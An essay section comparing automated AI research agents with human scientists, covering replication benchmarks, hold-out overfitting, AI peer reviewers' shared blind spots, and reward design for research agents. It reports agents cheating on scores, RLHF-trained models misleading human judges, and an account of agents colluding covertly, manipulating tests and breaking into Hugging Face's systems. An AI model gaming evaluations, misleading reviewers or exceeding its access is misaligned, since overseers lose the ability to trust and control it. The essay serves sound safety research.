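An agent gains less from automatically agreeing with findings when its tasks include both good and bad ones. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) uses 39 studies from SCORE that human teams had already tried to replicate, 20 successfully and 19 not. An agent that always reported a successful replication would be right only about half the time.

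The agent first extracts the details of the study and, where suitable data exist online, searches for a new dataset. It then preregisters a plan and runs the analysis with existing code or its own. Finally, it decides whether the new result is significant and matches the original pattern. Nguyen and colleagues compare its work with the human team's records at 3,128 points, so an agent can earn credit for a sound process as well as for the right verdict. They give the agent the new data after the search, so a failed search does not ruin the later stages.

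The tested agents used GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, all of which are now old models. They could design and run analyses effectively but struggled to find new data. Translating the original code into Python caused fewer crashes than running it in its own language, but sometimes changed the results.

Newer models may search better, but they cannot find data that nobody has collected. About half of the 39 studies were experiments that needed new participants, and the agents relied on data that human teams had already gathered. Replicating every result is therefore realistic for machine learning and simulations but much harder for research on people, where a developer may have to check results less often and impose larger penalties.

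The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) says the project's next benchmark will cover robustness, meaning whether a result holds when researchers analyse the same data in other reasonable ways. That would test agents on the problem the m-value tries to measure, and it needs no new data.

### Hold-outs that wear out

A developer can hold out some of the existing data for testing instead of collecting new data. A hold-out test works well once, but the agent learns a little about the hidden data from each score, and if it keeps submitting work, it can use that information to get a high score.

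Suppose a hold-out has 100 yes-or-no questions whose answers were set by coin tosses. An agent submits 100 sets of random guesses, and a typical set scores a few points above or below 50%. The agent reverses the answers in every set that scored below 50%, which raises the average to about 54%, and then combines the sets by majority vote. The combined answers will score about 79% on the hold-out but only about 50% on new questions. This agent is cheating deliberately, but an agent that honestly keeps whichever changes raise its score will also gradually fit the hold-out.

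Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, found a way to reuse a hold-out many more times. The analyst never sees the hold-out data directly. When the analyst asks how well a method performs, a program compares its score on the training data with its score on the hold-out. If the two are close, the program returns the training score, which the analyst already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hold-out score with random noise added. For example, the program returns 74% for a method that scores 74% in training and 73% on the hold-out, but might return 61% for one that scores 74% and 60%.

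The analyst learns very little about the hidden data except when a method has failed to generalise. The program allows a limited number of such failures and then retires the hold-out. This suits agents that make many sensible attempts, but outcome training could reach that limit quickly because it keeps producing attempts that exploit any weakness in the score. The added noise also makes small real improvements harder to detect.

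The simplest protection is to use the hold-out only once, after the agent has finished, as Anthropic did in August 2026 with its ten hidden benchmarks. In the same month, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia set out a protocol that combines a final hold-out with full logs of the work. The hold-out exposes a result that fits only the data the agent saw, even if nobody has time to read thousands of logged steps. The logs can reveal invented experiments, unreported tests and earlier looks at the hold-out, which a single final score would not show.

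Holding out data makes real effects harder to detect. If a test on all the data would detect an effect 79% of the time, a test on half of it would detect it only about 50% of the time. Selective replay lost almost exactly as much power in the simulation with the smaller effect, but it let the agent explore the whole dataset. A hold-out takes far less computation, though, and does not depend on the agent to describe its analysis accurately. Like a preregistered plan, a hold-out protects less when the agent's model has already learned about the data, so the safest hold-out may be data that have not been collected yet.

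### Experiments designed to refute a claim

A replication or a test on held-out data can also confirm a claim that is wrong for a consistent reason. One of Anthropic's agents told the strong model to pick its own most common answer, a trick that would have worked again on new mathematics problems of a similar kind. Researchers could expose it only by choosing problems on which the most common answer is usually wrong.

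A proposal from April 2026 would make this kind of test routine by requiring experiments designed to refute agents' claims. A developer could assign these experiments to a second agent, which would look for the conditions under which a claim is most likely to fail. For the gum experiment, the second agent might give another group of students a mint to see whether any sweet taste has the same effect.

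The second agent needs a carefully designed reward too. If it earns a point for every refutation, it has the same incentive to p-hack as the agent it is checking, but in the opposite direction. An agent that can run ten independent tests, each with 80% power, and report only the weakest result will "refute" a true effect 89% of the time. The developer could make the second agent register each test in advance and report them all, or train it on claims already known to be true or false and reward it for the right verdict.

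Agents might also respond by making claims too narrow or vague for any experiment to refute. A claim that gum "may help some students in some lessons" would survive almost any test, so the reward for surviving would have to be larger for claims that rule out more.

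## Where AI researchers differ from human scientists

Developers who use human science as a guide can underestimate how much rewards will distort AI researchers' work when the agents face stronger pressure or weaker checks than scientists do. They can also overestimate the problem when they have tools that universities and journals lack.

### Faster rewards and cheaper attempts

A scientist who publishes three papers a year for 30 years gets about 90 chances to learn what journals accept. Si and colleagues scored roughly 10,000 ideas in 40 rounds of training, and the algorithm used every score. Scientists also learn from teachers and colleagues, and the reward for a particular shortcut may come years later or never. In training, a shortcut that works is rewarded at once, which is how Khursheed's models learned to cheat. If we judge by the human record, we will therefore probably underestimate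 how fast a bad reward changes an AI researcher's behaviour. This evidence comes from programming, though, and a good reward should work just as fast.

Lack of time limits how much human scientists can p-hack, but AI agents can run many more tests. Suppose an agent runs 500 independent tests of effects that don't exist, and counts a result as significant only if its p-value is below 0.001. It has a 39% chance of at least one false positive, about the same as a scientist who runs ten tests at the usual threshold of 0.05. The threshold is fifty times stricter, but this only offsets running fifty times as many tests. Running more experiments can also lead to real discoveries. The forum post *takes on automating alignment* suggests that Anthropic's agents beat two human researchers at weak-to-strong supervision partly for this reason.

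Checking papers has also become cheap. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71, at about four cents each, though Litvak did not measure how many of its other complaints were wrong. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a similar test on astrophysics and machine-learning papers, the strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, but two specialised reviewers found almost no errors of any kind. Human science never had reviewers this cheap, so its record understates how much checking a developer can afford. But a reviewer who sees only the finished paper can't tell whether the researcher ran 499 other tests and left them out.

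### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Peer review works partly because a second person may notice what the first missed. Copies of a model share weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they tend to miss the same things. When Litvak ran the same models again, they found no additional errors.

Using a different model helps, but often not by much. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the chances that two reviewers accept a false claim, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that both accept it:

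$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If each reviewer accepts 10% of false claims, two independent reviewers will both accept 1% of them, and two identical reviewers 10%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models, using simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity for signs that it represents a claim as true. The correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At the 10% error rate, replacing one of two same-family reviewers with a model from another family would lower the share of false claims that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the same family but halving both error rates would lower the share to 2.0%. In the experiment, same-family pairs both accepted 9.8% of false claims and mixed pairs 8.9%, but with another kind of classifier the mixed pairs did slightly worse. A developer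 should therefore choose a reviewer mainly for its accuracy.

Larger panels have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors were so similar that the panel was only as informative as about two independent judges. By the same measure, human annotators provided four to six independent votes. This comparison favors the humans, because Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 annotators as correct, so errors shared by most people would not be counted.

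In a study of real peer reviews, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) also found that AI reviewers resemble one another. They asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The best AI reviewer scored higher than the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. But two AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two humans. The AI reviewers had the same instructions and a limit of five criticisms per paper, which may have increased the overlap. About a quarter of their criticisms were ones no human had raised, so the first AI reviewer added to a human panel may be worth more than the second or third.

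Litvak's results suggest that AI systems tend to miss the same errors. Eleven systems together found 93 of the 100 errors, but if their misses had been independent, systems this good would almost certainly have found all 100. The seven they missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's preregistration details and its statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged either omission. AI reviewers may therefore be worst at catching selective reporting, one of the main faults that human science would lead us to expect.

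Better models may not solve this, because both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Human peer review is unreliable, and review of AI systems by one another is less reliable still.

### Errors that training could hide

Agents also make mistakes that reviewers of human work do not expect, such as describing experiments that never took place. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tests whether a model is secretly deceptive and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model could infer from the name what the test is for. Experience with human science is a poor guide to such mistakes, but once reviewers know about one, they can often write a program to catch it.

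Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, are more worried about mistakes that stay hidden. Their May 2026 paper concerns *alignment research*, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They argue that agents could produce convincing but badly wrong evidence that a new AI system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The central argument has four steps:

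1. Some research tasks have no clear test of success, and people judge them wrongly in consistent ways. An example is deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one.
2. Developers train agents on these tasks by rewarding work that people approve of.
3. Training makes errors rarer if reviewers catch them, but not if reviewers miss them.
4. The errors that remain are therefore mostly ones that reviewers will miss again when they check the finished research.

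The first step is easy to accept, since reviewers of human research also miss many mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on 2,500 published AI papers and found an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, though the checker will have raised some false alarms. The second step is true only of some training, because developers also base rewards on tests and experimental results.

The last two steps do not by themselves make AI research worse than human research. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and reviewers catch 70. If training removes 63 of those 70 and none of the other 30, 37 errors remain, and reviewers catch seven. The share they catch falls from 70% to 19%, but the same 30 errors get through. For the published research to get worse, training must also create errors that reviewers miss, or make existing ones more convincing.

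*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows that the second of these can happen. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, with rewards that imitated human approval. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. The models barely became more accurate, but people accepted more of their mistakes. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

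The trained models invented more persuasive evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests people tried. The judges spent at least as much time as before, so laziness does not explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models misled people far less.

These judges had minutes, while a scientific reviewer may have days, and the models were small and did no research. Human authors write to please reviewers too, so Bowkis and colleagues claim only that agents face more of this pressure, and nobody seems to have measured how much more. They acknowledge that people can still catch many current errors fairly easily, but this is only mildly reassuring because their concern is with errors nobody has noticed.

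One reader of *automated alignment is harder than you think*, a summary of the paper posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that people will trust AI research less, so millions of AI-written papers might change opinions only as much as thousands of human ones. On this view, the main harm is wasted effort rather than false confidence.

Distrusting individual papers gives less protection when many papers share an error. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each present evidence that a new AI system is safe, and that all assume the same theory of how models behave. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is false and all ten are wrong. A sceptic who gives each paper a 60% chance of being wrong, but treats the papers as independent, would put the chance that all ten are wrong at only 0.6%, and so would be far too confident in the conclusion despite distrusting every paper.

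### Rewards that developers can rewrite

Nearly half a century passed between Rosenthal's proposal to judge studies by their procedures and the arrival of registered reports in mainstream psychology. No single university or journal could have changed the rewards of science. A developer can change an AI agent's reward before the next training run, so reform can happen faster than the history of human science would lead us to expect.

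Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), adds that developers have a commercial reason to get rewards right, because they want to automate many kinds of work that are hard to judge and reward hacking makes this harder. But a company in a hurry may be content with work that only looks good. Developers who want a better reward also have to find one, which took Salimi and colleagues dozens of attempts.

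Developers can also log everything an agent does and replay its work from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a scientist. Such logs showed that an agent in Research City had found another laboratory's experiment on the shared computers, mistaken it for its own earlier work and cited the results. In a human laboratory, it would have been hard to establish whether this was a misunderstanding or theft.

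Carlsmith points out that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system. Wen and colleagues adapted a detector that looks inside the model. The original had been almost perfect at spotting another model's deliberately planted flaws, but the adapted version did little better than chance on programs from the models they had trained.

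### No career to protect

An agent has no salary or professional rivals, so it has no built-in reason to prefer a positive result. The two communities of agents described earlier reported many negative results when these did not reduce their credit. The record of human publication bias probably overstates the bias to expect from agents like these.

However, training or a task can replace a career as an incentive. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found a hidden way to communicate. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and organised attempts to manipulate the tests. About 700 took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about how the tests worked. This shows that agents can go to great lengths for a good result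 without a career to advance, although they were not doing scientific research.

AI researchers also have no career to lose, which removes a restraint on fabrication. A scientist who invents data risks disgrace, which may be one reason so few admit to it. Törnberg points out that reputation means less for an agent, because its operator can copy it, replace it or give it a new identity. Törnberg therefore proposes holding the people or organisations that run agents responsible. Without the same restraint, AI researchers may fabricate data more often than the record of human science suggests.

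### Testing institutions on agents

Reformers of human science have had to rely mostly on comparisons between people who chose different practices. Two papers from late 2026 propose experiments on whole communities of agents. *A Society of Researchers*, from October, points out that the designer of an agent community can rerun it with a different share of risk-takers, which no funder can do with a decade of human science. The designer could also vary how long grants last, who sits on review panels and whether a negative result counts as a success.

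The paper proposes giving the same computing budget to three communities: one with grants and peer review, one where a central planner assigns the work, and one with no organisation. The team has not run this comparison, but it cites a small earlier study in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than agents working independently on the same budget.

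In November, Törnberg proposed comparing communities of AI agents while keeping their models, tasks and resources roughly constant and changing one rule at a time. For example, agents in one community might have to review others' papers before submitting their own, while agents in another could choose whether to review. Researchers would then test the communities using problems with known answers, papers with planted errors and replications by outsiders. Törnberg has set up a journal for agents, MoltJournal, to show how such rules could work, but has not published any results from it.

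Researchers could use this method to compare identical agents under rules that reward only positive results and under rules that reward all sound results equally, a comparison missing from earlier sections. They would need several communities under each set of rules, because an early chance discovery can steer everyone's later work. Research City, for example, converged on a single approach to training language models. The results might also become outdated quickly, as researchers found when they repeated the persona experiment on newer models.

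### Whether safety research can correct itself

Carlsmith finds hope in people's fairly good record of evaluating "normal science", such as physics and biology, where experts have often reached agreement and made clear progress. Carlsmith credits this record mainly to experiments, which keep testing ideas against the world, and mathematics, which provides formal ways to check an argument. Fields with less of either, such as economics, have more trouble settling disputes.

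Much alignment research is also experimental. For example, researchers can train a model on insecure code and see whether it misbehaves elsewhere. They can also look inside the model and repeat the experiment at computer speed, which gives them better access to their subject than most biologists have. Carlsmith therefore expects people to be able to judge AI-produced alignment experiments about as well as they judge other sciences. Agents could then run many experiments on how to evaluate the more philosophical work, which people have a much weaker record of judging. The agents need only match top human experts for this plan, so people would not have to judge superhuman research at the start.

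Bowkis and colleagues, however, argue that the success of science shows that people can correct their mistakes eventually, and is much weaker evidence that they can judge a result correctly the first time. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They abandoned the idea after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Expert judgement had been wrong for decades, and physics recovered because physicists had time to run more tests and nothing terrible happened in the meantime.

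Safety researchers cannot release a potentially dangerous system to find out whether it causes a catastrophe, so they must rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. If they wrongly conclude that the system is safe, its developer may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

The two sides agree on several points. Carlsmith accepts that developers may not get a second chance after a flawed safety assessment, and that putting the evidence together requires judgement as well as experiments. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science corrects itself well where hypotheses are easy to test. Most mistakes in alignment experiments are also harmless at first, and later experiments can expose them. The two sides disagree mainly about the step from many experimental results to a decision to release a system. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers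 can build the first trustworthy AI alignment researchers without major theoretical advances that experiments cannot check. Bowkis and colleagues think that even the early stages depend on judgements people often get wrong.

The record of human science supports both sides, depending on the field. Carlsmith's examples of success come mostly from the natural sciences, while much of the evidence of unreliable findings in earlier sections comes from psychology and the social sciences. Alignment researchers can control their experiments as well as physicists can, but they often want to measure something like honesty, which is as hard to define as many concepts in psychology. If they measure the wrong thing, they can still draw the wrong conclusion from an excellent experiment.

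Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to test people's judgement safely. Non-experts could use agents to evaluate research that experts can already judge, or agents could work on research problems that have already been solved but whose answers the agents have never seen. Either test would show how often people accept a convincing but wrong conclusion on a first reading. Some doubt would remain about systems more capable than any expert.

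### Where a check is decisive

The comparison with human science hardly applies to mathematics that a computer can check. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, makes the false-positive rate $\alpha$ in Ioannidis's formula practically zero, so nearly every accepted result is true however many attempts the agent made. An agent can therefore legitimately discard 500 failed proofs and submit the next one if it passes, though a statistical result found the same way would probably be a false positive. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false proofs by language models, but those are a danger only when a person does the checking.

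Even here, the formal statement may not mean what the mathematician intended, and an agent can still exaggerate the importance of a correct theorem.

An automatic check makes a field an exception only if the check is complete. A valid proof covers every case in the theorem, but Wen's models wrote faulty programs that passed every test their judges tried, because those tests covered only a few inputs.
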